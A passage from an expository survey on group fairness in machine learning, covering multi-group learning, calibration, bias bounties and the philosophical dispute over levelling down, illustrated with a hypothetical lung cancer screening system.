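| Rule | Awake for | Loss on S | Loss on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global rule | Everyone | 1 | 0 |
| B's rule | Everyone | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| S's rule | Members of S | 0.2 | Asleep |

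If B hides its rule, AdaNormalHedge soon learns to use S's rule for members of S, with a loss of 0.2. For everyone else, only the global rule is awake, and its loss is zero. The average loss across B is therefore 0.1.

If B reveals its rule, the algorithm has two rules to choose from for people outside S. The global rule is perfect for them, but its overall record is very poor because each member of S lowers it by about 0.8, while each other person raises it by at most 0.2. Its weight falls to zero, and the algorithm uses it at most half the time. People outside S then have an average loss of at least 0.1, so revealing the rule raises the average loss across B to at least 0.15, an increase of at least half.

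This doesn't violate the regret guarantee, because the best single rule for B has an average loss of 0.2 and the algorithm does no worse. But the algorithm keeps only one record for the global rule, and that record doesn't show that the rule is useless for one half of the population and perfect for the other. Blum and Lykouris expect the same problem in other sleeping-experts algorithms that give each rule a single weight.

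If the school or lender listed the people outside S as a separate group, with its own copy of the global rule, the guarantee would drive their average loss towards zero, but somebody would have to know that this group mattered. Blum and Lykouris prove that running a separate standard algorithm for every combination of groups removes the incentive to hide rules. Each algorithm does about as well as the best rule for its combination and no better, so taking a rule away can't produce a lasting gain. With 20 groups, however, there could be more than a million combinations.

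They asked whether an efficient algorithm could remove the incentive too. Acharya and colleagues' method doesn't, at least if each group's learner simply looks for the best of that group's rules. In the example, B's learner would choose B's rule for everyone, and the average loss would be 0.2, compared with 0.1 if B hid that rule. Okoroafor, like Deng and colleagues, made the search for rules more efficient but did not address whether groups would reveal them, and this question also appears to be unanswered.

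## Patient risk models that must serve many overlapping groups

A hospital that wants to predict which patients will die or be readmitted within a month can usually learn from a large, fixed set of past records, rather than from one person at a time, as the school and the lender did. But one risk model has many users. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of intensive-care doctors, discharge planners and actuaries, who each care about different patients and different kinds of mistake. These groups of patients overlap, since one patient can be over 65, diabetic and from a particular clinic.

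Average accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy in any one of these groups. Deng and Hsu (2024), in *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups*, point out that a model can be correct for 95% of people overall but only 50% of an important group that makes up a tenth of the population, in which case all of its errors fall in that group. The group with the high error rate may also be one that nobody has labelled. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, describe a model for lung cancer images that concentrates its errors on aggressive cancers because they are less common.

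Rothblum and Yona formalized the task of avoiding this as *multi-group learning*. The hospital must use a fixed data set to produce one predictor f that meets the performance-based requirement, with benchmark class H and allowance ε, for every group g in a large collection G. As with separate models for each group, f may have to lie outside H. The main difficulty is again how to handle people who belong to two groups, such as the clinic's older patients.

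### A measure that no single model can satisfy

Whether the task is possible depends on how the hospital measures performance. It is possible if the hospital uses total error. Blum and Lykouris constructed a case in which it is impossible if the hospital uses the average of the false positive rate and the false negative rate, even though that measure seems just as reasonable.

Suppose groups A and B have 100 patients each and share 20 of them. All 80 patients who are only in A will have a heart attack, and none of the 80 who are only in B will. Of the 20 shared patients, 10 will have one, and nothing in the records indicates which. Each group has a good rule of its own:

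| | Prediction for unshared patients | Prediction for shared patients | False positive rate | False negative rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's rule, measured on A | Heart attack | No heart attack | 0 | 10/90 | 1/18 |
| B's rule, measured on B | No heart attack | Heart attack | 10/90 | 0 | 1/18 |

A single model has to treat the shared patients in one way. Suppose it is right about everyone else and predicts a heart attack for a share p of the 20. Because the outcomes of these patients are coin tosses, the averages are

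A: ½ × [p + (1 − p)/9]

B: ½ × [(1 − p) + p/9]

If p is at least 1/2, group A's average is at least 5/18, and if p is at most 1/2, group B's average is at least 5/18. So even with more data or a better algorithm, one group's average always exceeds 1/4, the limit Blum and Lykouris give. This happens even though each group has a rule that achieves 1/18.

A mistake about a patient who belongs to both groups affects each group's error rate differently. Only 10 patients in A will not have a heart attack, so one false positive raises A's false positive rate by 10 percentage points. B has 90 such patients, so the same mistake raises its rate by about 1.1 percentage points.

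| Mistake about one shared patient | Added to A's average | Added to B's average |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | 1/20 | 1/180 |
| False negative | 1/180 | 1/20 |

With total error, either mistake about a shared patient adds 1/100 to each group's error. Whatever the hospital predicts for the shared patients, it will get 10 of them wrong on average, so both groups will have an error of 10%, the lowest either can get.

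The hospital can still treat a missed heart attack as worse than a false alarm, as long as it gives each kind of mistake a fixed weight per patient. The diabetes researchers did this when they valued a detected case at 70 tests.

### Which measures work

Rothblum and Yona looked for a general test of which measures let one model serve many overlapping groups. A measure works if a group's loss is the average of its members' losses, as with total error. Calibration also works, although it doesn't have this form. Whether a score of 20% is accurate depends on everyone who received that score.

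When exactly one prediction is best for a single patient whose risk is known, a measure works for every collection of groups and every benchmark class if and only if the best prediction for each patient depends on that patient's own features and risk, not on who else is in the group.

For one direction of the proof, suppose the best prediction for each patient doesn't depend on the group. The hospital can then give each patient that prediction, and no group could do better. For the other direction, suppose that in some population the best predictions for the individual patients, taken together, are not the best for the population. Let G contain each patient as a group of one, plus the whole population. Any model then does worse than the best possible for either some patient or the whole population.

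The average of the two error rates fails this test. To minimise it for a group, the hospital should flag the patients whose risk is above the group's base rate. Flagging a patient with risk r removes r expected false negatives and adds 1 − r expected false positives. The false negative rate divides the first by the number of patients with the outcome, and the false positive rate divides the second by the number without it. In the example, the base rate is 90% in A and 10% in B, so a shared patient with a 50% risk is below the best threshold for A and above the best one for B.

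A measure that combines accuracy with a penalty for treating similar people differently also fails. Suppose the patients in both S and T have the outcome, those only in S don't, and the penalty counts these two sets of patients as similar. If the penalty is heavy enough, the loss on S is lowest when everyone in S gets a negative prediction, but the loss on T is lowest when the shared patients get a positive one.

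Rothblum and Yona give a learning algorithm for any measure that passes the test and that a sample can estimate reliably. The algorithm builds a risk model and uses it to simulate outcomes for patients. The model's risks are the true risks in the simulated data, so decisions based on the model are the best possible there for every group. The algorithm runs a statistical test for each pair of a group and a benchmark rule, and adjusts the model until every test gives nearly the same result on simulated and real outcomes. The decisions must then do nearly as well as every benchmark rule on real patients too.

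The number of records this needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. But Tosh and Hsu calculate that it also grows as 1/ε⁸, so halving ε multiplies it by 256.

### A list of corrections

Tosh and Hsu proposed a much simpler method, and Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022) independently arrived at an equivalent one in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*. The model is a list of instructions such as "if the patient is over 65, use this rule", and the first instruction that applies to a patient determines the prediction.

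1. Start with one rule for everybody.
2. Look for a group g and a rule h such that h makes clearly fewer errors on g than the current list does.
3. Put "if the patient is in g, use h" at the front of the list.
4. Repeat until no such pair is left.

In an example with 1,000 patients, 300 are over 65, 200 come from one clinic and 100 belong to both groups. The numbers are errors.

| | Over 65 only (200) | Both (100) | Clinic only (100) | Neither (600) | Total |
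|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | 60 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 170 |
| Over-65 rule added | 20 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 110 |
| Clinic rule added in front | 20 | 18 | 5 | 60 | 103 |
| Over-65 rule added in front again | 20 | 10 | 5 | 60 | 95 |

The clinic's rule reduces errors among the clinic's patients from 30 to 23. But it is worse than the over-65 rule for patients who are in both groups, so errors among the over-65s rise from 30 to 38. The search detects this increase and puts the over-65 rule back in front. Errors among the over-65s return to 30, and errors among the clinic's patients fall to 15, fewer than the 23 under the clinic's own rule.

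The search must end because every correction also lowers the total number of errors. If the hospital starts with 170 errors and accepts only corrections that remove at least five, it can accept at most 34 corrections. Adding a group to the collection therefore doesn't force the hospital to give up overall accuracy. In minimax training with a fixed class of models, by contrast, protecting more groups can raise the overall error.

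### Inviting outsiders to find the groups

Globus-Harris and colleagues designed their version for *bias bounties*, in which an organization rewards outsiders for finding groups that its model serves badly. Participants submit a group together with a better rule for it. The rule shows that improvement is possible, whereas a high error rate may only mean that the group is hard to predict (their example is photographs of partly hidden faces). Participants can propose any group they can define from the recorded features, so nobody has to list the groups in advance.

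The organization checks each submission on held-back data. A participant who could submit many pairs might eventually find one that fits those records by chance, so the check uses statistical techniques designed for repeated use of the same data. Submissions that pass join the list automatically. The full method also keeps earlier versions of the model. If a correction makes predictions noticeably worse for a group that had already been improved, the method returns that group's members to a version that worked better for them. The last row of the table shows such a repair.

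Participants' payments depend on the group's size multiplied by the improvement, so the organization can bound the total cost in advance. Globus-Harris and colleagues ran a first trial in an undergraduate class at the University of Pennsylvania. They contrast their method with Twitter's 2021 bounty for its image-cropping algorithm, in which human judges assessed written entries over a week. Those judges could consider any kind of harm, while the automatic method detects only avoidable errors.

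*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) reports a concern that companies running their own bounties have a conflict of interest and little incentive to use what they learn. Automatic updating partly addresses the lack of incentive, but the company still chooses the data and decides what counts as an error.

### How many patient records it takes

Decision lists are easy to read, but their guarantee is weak. Tosh and Hsu also give a second method, which adapts the sleeping-experts approach to a fixed data set and has a much better guarantee. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 records, the smallest group has 1,000 of them, and there are 10,000 pairs of a group and a rule. Ignoring constants, the limits are:

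| Patients in the group | Extra errors per 100, decision list | Extra errors per 100, second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97 | 9.6 |
| 50,000 | 26 | 1.4 |

The decision list's limit for a large group is poor partly because it also depends on the size of the smallest group. The second method has two drawbacks. It produces a random mixture of as many predictors as there are records, and it has to list every rule and group.

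Deng and Hsu avoid this choice when the groups are nested, meaning that any two are either separate or one inside the other. Their method starts with everybody and works down to smaller groups, producing a single readable decision tree that matches the better guarantee. On twelve US Census data sets, they predicted income, employment and health coverage for nested groups, such as those formed by dividing people by race, then sex, then age. The tree was consistently at least as accurate as the decision list on held-out people, and more accurate than one model trained on everyone. But "over 65" and "from this clinic" are not nested. The hospital could divide patients by clinic and then by age, but then the over-65s as a whole would not be a protected group.

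Okoroafor settled how much data the general problem requires, up to logarithmic factors. The answer uses the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible a class of rules is. It is the largest number of people that rules in the class can divide in every possible way. Rules of the form "older than t" have dimension 1, because no such rule picks out the younger of two people without the older. If d_G is the dimension of the groups and d_H that of the benchmark rules, the number of records needed is of order

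(d_G + d_H)/ε²

With a combined dimension of 50 and an ε of 0.01, that is 500,000 records, ignoring constants. Under mild conditions on the two classes, no method can succeed with substantially fewer records in the worst case, even with unlimited computing power.

Okoroafor's algorithm reaches this limit without listing the groups, provided that it has a search routine that finds the best group and rule together. Okoroafor proves that this joint search can be intractable even when it is easy to search for groups alone or rules alone. The basic algorithm randomizes its predictions, but a second version always gives the same patient the same prediction, if the possible patient records can be put in a computable order.

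### When every group has a perfect rule

The hospital needs far less data if, for every group, some benchmark rule makes no mistakes. A few hundred patients are then enough to detect a rule that is wrong 1% of the time, because a single error disqualifies it. When even the best rule makes errors, the hospital has to estimate small differences between error rates, which requires many more patients.

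Tosh and Hsu showed that this speeds up learning when the number of groups is finite. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to infinitely many groups of finite dimension. The table shows how many records are needed to keep the extra error below one percentage point in every group with at least 10% of patients. The figures are for d_G = 10 and d_H = 40 and leave out constants and most logarithmic factors. The first two rows use Okoroafor's limits.

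| Situation | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Any overlapping groups | 50 million |
| Each patient is in at most 1,024 groups, and the hospital can list them | 5 million |
| Every group has a perfect rule | 50,000 |

The middle row applies, for instance, if the groups are all the combinations of ten attributes.

Ardeshir and colleagues get their result by searching for a model that fits all the past data and agrees, on each group, with some benchmark rule. This search is intractable in general (NP-hard), even when there are few groups and the benchmark class is easy to search. They suggest training one rule per group and then combining them, which is practical if the number of groups is moderate.

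In *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning*, Bergam, Deng and Hsu (2026) found the best possible rate at which error shrinks with more records when perfect rules exist. If someone fixes the group to be checked before seeing the data, the expected error can shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records. If the guarantee must cover whichever group turns out worst, an extra factor of log n is unavoidable in general.

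Perfect rules are unlikely in medicine, since two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. The weaker conditions that Sun and colleagues identified are more realistic, and their method doesn't need to be told which groups meet them. It learns quickly about those groups and at the ordinary speed about the rest. They also show that fast learning requires a group's best rule to be clearly better in every part of the group where patients have the same memberships, not just on average over the group.

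### What the guarantee allows in a small group

The ε in Okoroafor's limit is not an allowance for each group. It limits the extra error multiplied by the group's share of the population:

(share of patients in g) × [err_g(f) − err_g(h)] ≤ ε

The decision list comes with a guarantee of the same form, since it stops when no correction would remove enough errors overall. Suppose a hospital network has a million patients and ε is 0.001, which sounds strict. That permits 1,000 avoidable errors in any group:

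| Group's share of patients | Patients | Extra error allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 1% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100% |

The guarantee gives the smallest group no protection, because a model could be wrong about every member and still satisfy it. Reducing the allowance for the 1% group to one percentage point would require an ε ten times smaller and a hundred times as much data.

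Bounty hunters would also favor large groups, because their payment depends on the group's size. Removing ten percentage points of error from a group with 1% of patients earns no more than removing 0.2 points from a group with half of all patients.

Some of the extra error for small groups is unavoidable because they have fewer outcomes to learn from, but some comes from the method. Tosh and Hsu's better guarantee depends on the number of records from the group itself, and the allowance in *Panprediction* grows only with the square root of the group's rarity. With ε at 0.001, that allowance would be 1% instead of 10% for a group with 1% of patients.

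### Multicalibration

So far the hospital has judged a model by its decisions. Many hospitals want a risk score instead, so that different staff can act on it at different thresholds. *Multicalibration*, which *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced, requires the score to be calibrated within every group in the collection. A model can be calibrated overall without meeting this requirement. Suppose 1,000 patients get a score of 20%, and 200 of them have the outcome:

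| Patients with a score of 20% | Number | With the outcome | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| 65 or younger | 700 | 110 | 16% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

A doctor who treats patients above a 25% risk would wrongly leave these 300 older patients untreated. To correct the model, the developer can give the two age groups different scores, then look for another group whose actual risk at some score doesn't match that score. The 2017 paper proves that a multicalibrated model exists for any collection of large groups, and that it need be only slightly more complex than a description of the groups.

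*Multiaccuracy* is a weaker requirement that each group's average score match its base rate. If everyone in a group has a 20% risk, and the model gives half of them 10% and the other half 30%, it passes this test but isn't multicalibrated.

Multicalibration, like ordinary calibration, never conflicts with accuracy, because the true risks satisfy it for every group at once. It can also help a model compete with the benchmark rules. Balakrishnan and colleagues use a related condition that they call *step calibration*. Among the members of a group whose predicted risk and benchmark-model score each fall below a chosen level, the average prediction must match the average outcome. This must hold for every choice of group, benchmark model and levels. A model that meets this condition does nearly as well on every group as the best benchmark rule, for a very wide range of ways to weigh errors. The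 intensive-care doctor and the actuary could use the same score, each converting it into the decision that suits how they weigh errors.

The implication doesn't hold in reverse. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that a model can match every benchmark rule, for many kinds of loss at once, and still be badly wrong on average. Suppose half of all patients have the outcome, and no benchmark rule can distinguish them from the rest. The best benchmark rule then gives everyone a 50% risk. A model that gives 100% to the patients who will have the outcome and 50% to everybody else does at least as well for every patient. But its average score is 75% rather than 50%, and nobody with a score of 50% has the outcome. A hospital that needs accurate scores should therefore test calibration directly, because beating a weak benchmark doesn't establish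 it.

Multicalibration requires more data than calibration over the whole population. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the number of records needed grows with 1/ε³ rather than 1/ε². With ε at 0.01, that is a million records instead of 10,000, before constants and logarithmic factors. The extra records are needed when the number of groups grows as ε shrinks, but not when the number of groups is small and fixed. The paper's error measure also weights each group by its size, so it too gives little weight to errors in small groups.

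### Equal rates across many groups

Balance requirements can also cover many groups. The usual argument for this is an example from Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*. People are blue or green and male or female, in equal numbers, and the outcome is a coin toss unrelated to either attribute. A model gives a positive decision only to blue men and green women. It looks balanced when each attribute is considered separately, because the false positive rate is 50% for men, women, blue people and green people, but the rate is 100% for blue men and zero for blue women. Kearns and colleagues call this *fairness gerrymandering*.

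A performance-based test of total error would not detect it either. Since the outcome is a coin toss, every possible model, including this one, is wrong for half of each group. If a positive decision is a burden, such as detention, blue men have a serious complaint that only a balance test would reveal.

Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the gap for every group in a large collection:

(share of people who are in g and have y = 0) × |false positive rate in g − overall false positive rate| ≤ γ

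For blue men the left-hand side is 1/8 × 1/2, or about 0.06. As with ε, the same γ allows a wider gap in a smaller group.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) enforces the limit by simulating a game in which an auditor looks for the group with the worst violation and a learner retrains the model to reduce it. The paper shows that the auditor's task is as hard as the standard learning problem of finding a group whose membership predicts the model's decisions a little better than chance. No known method solves that problem efficiently in every case, so the experiments use approximations.

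Requiring equal flagging rates across many overlapping groups can make a model useless. Suppose a hospital's model uses only age band, clinic and previous admissions, and the groups include every combination of the three. Patients with the same combination look identical to the model, so it must flag all of them or none, unless it chooses at random. It can then equalize the rates only by flagging everyone, no one, or every patient with the same probability, as in the admissions lottery. Requiring equal false positive rates has the same result if each combination includes somebody without the outcome. Rothblum and Yona warn that parity over a rich collection of groups may require such trivial predictions, or deliberately worse ones for some groups.

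The hospital can still meet the performance-based requirement for all the same groups by predicting the more common outcome for each combination of the three features. No model using only those features could make fewer errors on any combination, or on any larger group made up of them.

In practice, balance over many groups may reduce accuracy much less than this. Kearns and colleagues tested their method on four data sets, predicting violent crime rates in communities, bar exam results, students' grades and income. They report large gains in fairness with mild losses of accuracy. They also found that models balanced only on single attributes such as race or sex often had substantial gaps in subgroups, so the gerrymandering does occur in real data. However, they defined groups only by protected attributes, between 3 and 18 per data set, which left the models free to use other information.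 They also allowed some inequality, and measured the results on the training data, which had about 2,000 records or fewer per data set.

### The choice of groups and benchmark rules

If G contained every possible group and H every possible model, only the best predictor that the recorded features allow could pass with ε = 0. No hospital can check that with a finite number of records. Under the (d_G + d_H)/ε² bound, adding groups or models without adding data weakens the guarantee for all of them, so somebody has to decide which to include.

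Rothblum and Yona's warning about manipulation applies here because a collection of thousands of groups can look thorough and still leave out the one that matters. A benchmark class can also be inadequate by accident. If every rule in H uses blood pressure readings that one clinic takes carelessly, a model can do as well as the best rule for that clinic and still predict its patients' risk badly.

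Globus-Harris and colleagues describe two more problems that no search through existing records can find. The hospital may have collected data from unrepresentative members of a group, so the model only appears to serve that group well. Or it may not have recorded the features that best predict the group's outcomes. They suggest that a bounty could at least indicate the second problem. If many participants have searched and a group's error is still high, the hospital probably needs better data about that group.

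## Lung cancer screening and the dispute over levelling down

A hospital with poor data on one group of patients may be unable, for now, to predict that group's risks more accurately. It can still make its error rates equal by making its predictions for other patients less accurate. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use a hypothetical lung cancer system to argue that the hospital shouldn't do this, and that common fairness methods do it by default.

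Their system labels patients as high or low risk, and doctors follow up the high-risk ones. It has lower *recall* for Black patients than for white patients, meaning that it detects a smaller share of their future cancers (recall is one minus the false negative rate). Perhaps most of the training data came from white patients, or Black patients' records are less complete. The developers respond in two steps:

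1. They change the label from low to high risk for the Black patients about whom the system is least certain. The system then detects more cancers and raises more false alarms. The developers stop when further false alarms would be unacceptable.
2. A gap remains, so they change some white patients from high to low risk until recall is equal. The system now misses more cancers among white patients and detects no more among Black patients.

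Mittelstadt and colleagues accept the first step because a missed cancer does much more harm than an unnecessary scan. The second step is levelling down.

### Why the second step is cheap

A requirement of equal recall leaves the level of recall open. A system that detects 80% of cancers in both groups satisfies it, and so does one that detects 70%, or none. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that passes, and the way to lose the least accuracy is to change the least certain predictions. Changing a patient with risk r from low to high adds 1 − r expected false alarms and removes r expected misses, so the total number of errors changes by

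(1 − r) − r = 1 − 2r

Changing the classification of a patient with cancer risk r from high to low adds 2r − 1 expected errors, and the reverse change adds 1 − 2r. Both numbers are close to zero when r is near 50%, but each such change shifts the expected number of detected cancers by about 0.5.

Suppose 100 patients in each group will develop lung cancer, and the system detects 60 of the Black patients and 80 of the white patients. The developers could make three changes:

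| Change | Cancers detected | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Black patients with a 40% risk, from low to high | +10 | +15 | +5 |
| 50 Black patients with a 20% risk, from low to high | +10 | +40 | +30 |
| 15 white patients with a 67% risk, from high to low | −10 | −5 | +5 |

The first change raises recall for Black patients to 70%. Closing the rest of the gap adds 30 errors with the second change but only five with the third, so software that maximises accuracy will combine the first and third changes. Recall is then 70% in both groups, and the system detects 140 cancers in total, the same number as at the start.

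Giving missed cancers more weight doesn't solve the problem. If one missed cancer is as bad as ten false alarms, the best threshold for every patient drops to about 9%, and the least harmful changes are then among patients with a risk near 9%. The diabetes policy with equal false negative rates followed the same pattern, lowering the threshold for White patients and raising it for Asian patients.

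### Two toolkits and an advertising system

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. With Fairlearn, they trained decision trees on the Adult data set, a standard collection of US census records used to predict who has a high income. They let the trees grow to ten levels instead of four so that the trees could treat men and women differently, then enforced three kinds of equality, one at a time.

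| Rate that had to be equal | Group whose rate rose | Group whose rate fell |
|---|---|---|
| Positive decisions | Women | Men |
| True positives | Women | Men |
| True negatives | Men | Women |

They reweighted the training data with a method from IBM's toolkit, and again women's results rose while men's fell. (They name a German credit data set in the text but the Adult data in the caption.) Some of IBM's other examples failed to improve fairness even on their own training data.

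Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that these runs don't show the losses were avoidable. But the runs do expose a problem with developers reporting only the gap between groups, which is zero whether recall is 80% in both groups or 70% in both. For one group to gain while the other loses, the model must be able to tell the groups apart and developers must check errors on new data. Otherwise every group can lose, as Zietlow and colleagues found with photographs.

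Something similar has happened in practice. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers certain ads so that their audience would be more balanced. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that the new system reduced the differences measured under the settlement but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement's measures do not prevent Meta from complying in this way.

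### The levelling-down objection

Philosophers have long asked whether there is anything good about equality of this kind. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) distinguishes two reasons for wanting people to be equally well off. *Telic* egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself, while *deontic* egalitarians think we should aim for equality for some other moral reason, usually because inequality that people produce or maintain can be unjust.

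Parfit's levelling-down objection targets the telic view, which holds that inequality is bad in itself. If that view is right, removing inequality is in one way an improvement, however it happens. It would then be in one way better if everyone who can see went blind, even though this would not help people who are already blind, and many people find that impossible to believe.

Most telic egalitarians also care about how well off people are, so they can reply that mass blindness would be much worse overall. Parfit (2012) rejects this defence because a moral theory can also be wrong about which facts make an outcome better or worse, and the objection is that there would be nothing good about the change. Deontic egalitarians avoid this objection more easily, because they can hold that people who are worse off through no fault of their own have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but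 no claim to have others brought down.

Temkin defends the telic view in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*. He thinks the objection gets its force from a principle he calls the Slogan, which holds that one situation can't be worse or better than another in any respect unless it is worse or better for somebody. The principle has counterexamples, although it sounds obvious. Suppose a policy of living for today changes who is born later, and the people who are born have lives that are worth living but much worse than the lives of those who would otherwise have been born. The policy seems worse in some respect, yet the later people can't complain that it harmed them, because without it they would never have existed. It also seems bad if the wicked fare better than the good, even if the good are no worse off as a result.

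Parfit's own alternative is also hard to reconcile with the Slogan. On the *priority view*, benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Parfit compares this to altitude: people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, but not because others are lower down. In the same way, a badly-off person's need is urgent even if nobody else is better off. If we can give the same benefit to either a badly-off person or a well-off one, most people who hold the priority view think the outcome is better when the badly-off person gets it. They too judge outcomes by something more than the benefits to individuals, so Temkin argues that they can't use the thought behind the Slogan against egalitarians.

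Temkin accepts that a world where everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world where only some are, because it is unfair for some people to be worse off through no fault of their own. He still wouldn't blind anyone: "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." This defends the coherence of the telic view well, but gives little positive reason to accept it. Cases involving future generations or the wicked could show that the Slogan is false without showing that equality is another exception to it.

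The screening case doesn't depend on whether Parfit or Temkin is right. An egalitarian like Temkin could see some good in the second step and still reject it because of the ten missed cancers. It is also doubtful that the step does this good, because Parfit and Temkin are discussing how well off people are, whereas recall is a rate for a group. The second step equalizes the two rates by leaving ten more people with undetected cancer, without changing the outcome for any Black patient.

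### Which fairness requirement fits which view

Enforcing a balance requirement for its own sake, regardless of the losses, matches the strictest form of telic egalitarianism. Mittelstadt and colleagues think most researchers adopted this position by accident, because gaps between groups are easy to measure.

Minimax fairness resembles an extreme version of the priority view in which only the worst-off group matters. However, the group with the highest prediction error needn't be worst off in any other way. A rich group with unusual medical histories might have the highest error, but it would have no special claim under the priority view.

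Minimum standards resemble the *sufficiency view*, which holds that everyone should have enough and that inequality above that level is acceptable. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) warns that some versions can still level down. If a rule requires the same share of each group to have enough, a decision-maker can comply by lowering that share in every group.

The performance-based requirement is closest to what Parfit calls non-comparative justice, where what people are due depends only on facts about them and not on how others are treated. It also partly resembles the priority view, on which being badly off is bad because one is worse off than one might have been. But the requirement gives no extra weight to a group for being poor or ill. If the benchmark counts only total errors, the requirement would even permit the original screening system, since labelling everyone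 above 50% as high risk makes the fewest errors in both groups. The first step would be justified only if the benchmark counted a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm.

These ideas can also be combined. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) adds a baseline for each group to an equality requirement, so that nobody can satisfy it by levelling down. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* uses a similar condition, under which no group's risk may exceed its risk under the baseline model. The choice of measure matters here too. If "risk" meant total errors, the condition would forbid the first step, which adds five errors among Black patients while detecting ten more cancers.

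### Gaps as a sign of neglect

The better arguments for balance requirements concern what we can learn from them, what they make decision-makers do, and how they affect people's standing. Few supporters want equality regardless of the consequences.

The simplest argument for balance-based fairness is that a gap in detection rates can reveal neglect and show where to look for it. Patients don't need to know about benchmark classes to see that a system detects 60% of cancers in one group and 80% in another. A performance-based audit might miss the problem if every available model learned from the same poor records, because none would do better for Black patients.

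Mittelstadt and colleagues agree that gaps are useful warnings, but argue that a hospital can measure a gap without being forced to close it. They cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In the screening case, the second step removes the gap and therefore the warning, but the system still misses 30 of every 100 cancers among Black patients, and nobody has improved those patients' records.

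This answer works against automatic enforcement, but a hospital that only has to publish a gap may do nothing about it. It would be reasonable to require the hospital to find out why the gap exists. The cause could be missing data, which is fixable, or a different distribution of risk, as in diabetes screening.

### Making the decision-maker pay

The second argument is about incentives. Hardt and colleagues show how much poor prediction can cost a lender that must equalize error rates. They use the credit-score data from the lending simulations and assume that the lender breaks even on applicants with an 82% chance of not defaulting. The table compares the lender's profit with what it would earn by choosing the most profitable threshold for each racial group.

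| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds reduces a lender's profit because the lender has to classify everyone as poorly as it classifies the group whose outcomes are hardest to predict. Better predictions for that group would recover part of the lost profit, so the lender has an incentive to improve them. This incentive is especially valuable to a small group. Without a fairness rule, a lender may find that a small group isn't worth the effort of understanding, but under equalized odds, poor predictions for that group reduce the lender's profit on everyone.

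Suppose 900 white patients and 100 Black patients will develop cancer, and better records would raise the highest achievable recall for Black patients from 70% to 80%. If the system already detects 80% of white patients' cancers, the better records lead to ten more detected cancers. If the hospital has to keep recall equal, they lead to 100 more, because recall for white patients can also rise from 70% to 80%. The equality rule therefore makes the benefit of better records ten times as large, but 90 of those 100 cancers are ones the system had missed only because of that rule.

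Patients bear most of this loss, whereas a lender bears its own lost profit. The patients can't improve the data and may not know that the system could have found their cancer.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down could sometimes work as pressure. Developers might temporarily withhold the more accurate predictions for white patients, so that hospitals could not buy a good product until it also worked for Black patients. This would be most effective if white patients were the largest market. But the developers would have to level down deliberately, say that they were doing so, and plan to stop. Software that equalizes two numbers and reports success without disclosing the levelling down creates no such pressure. Fining hospitals for failing to collect better data would impose the cost on them directly, without requiring that cancers be missed.

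### What unequal service expresses

The third argument is that unequal service can express a group's lower standing. Some egalitarians object to inequality mainly because it undermines people's ability to live together as equal citizens. Among patients with cancer, the original screening system misses Black patients at twice the rate of white patients. Black patients who learn this may reasonably conclude that the hospital cares less about them, and hearing that the system maximises accuracy won't reassure them.

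Mittelstadt and colleagues reply that levelling down can be an insult too. They give the example of Jackson, Mississippi, which closed all its public pools when it had to stop segregating them. The US Supreme Court allowed this in 1971. In another case, a school refused a pregnant student entry to the National Honor Society. After she won in court, the school district cancelled the ceremony and left the programme, so everyone was treated equally but she never received the honour.

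Their example on the other side is Benton County, Oregon, which stopped issuing marriage licenses to anyone while the state decided whether same-sex couples could marry. Gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. The county intended the halt to be temporary and part of an effort to extend marriage to more people.

The hospital's second step is quite different from both of these. Jackson could have opened its pools to everybody, whereas the hospital has already done what it can for Black patients with the data it has, so the second step needn't express contempt. But it could do more lasting harm, because couples in Benton County could marry later, while a patient whose cancer goes undetected for a year may have lost the chance of a cure. If the hospital wants to show Black patients that they count equally, paying for better records and more follow-up would be more convincing than giving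 white patients worse care.

The argument is stronger if follow-up scans are scarce. Moving a white patient to the low-risk group would then free a scan for a Black patient. Because somebody gains, this is redistribution rather than levelling down, and it may reduce the total benefit only slightly. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city with $10,000 to spend on rides to court for 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents, where Black residents live farther away on average and their rides cost more. The policy that increased attendance most got 730 more people to court and gave Black residents about 30% of the rides. Giving them half the rides reduced the number to 710, a loss that a city could reasonably accept for a more equal distribution.

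### Minimum rates for every group

Instead of equality, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose *minimum rate constraints*. The developer picks a minimum m and then finds the most accurate model for which

recall in group g ≥ m, for every group g

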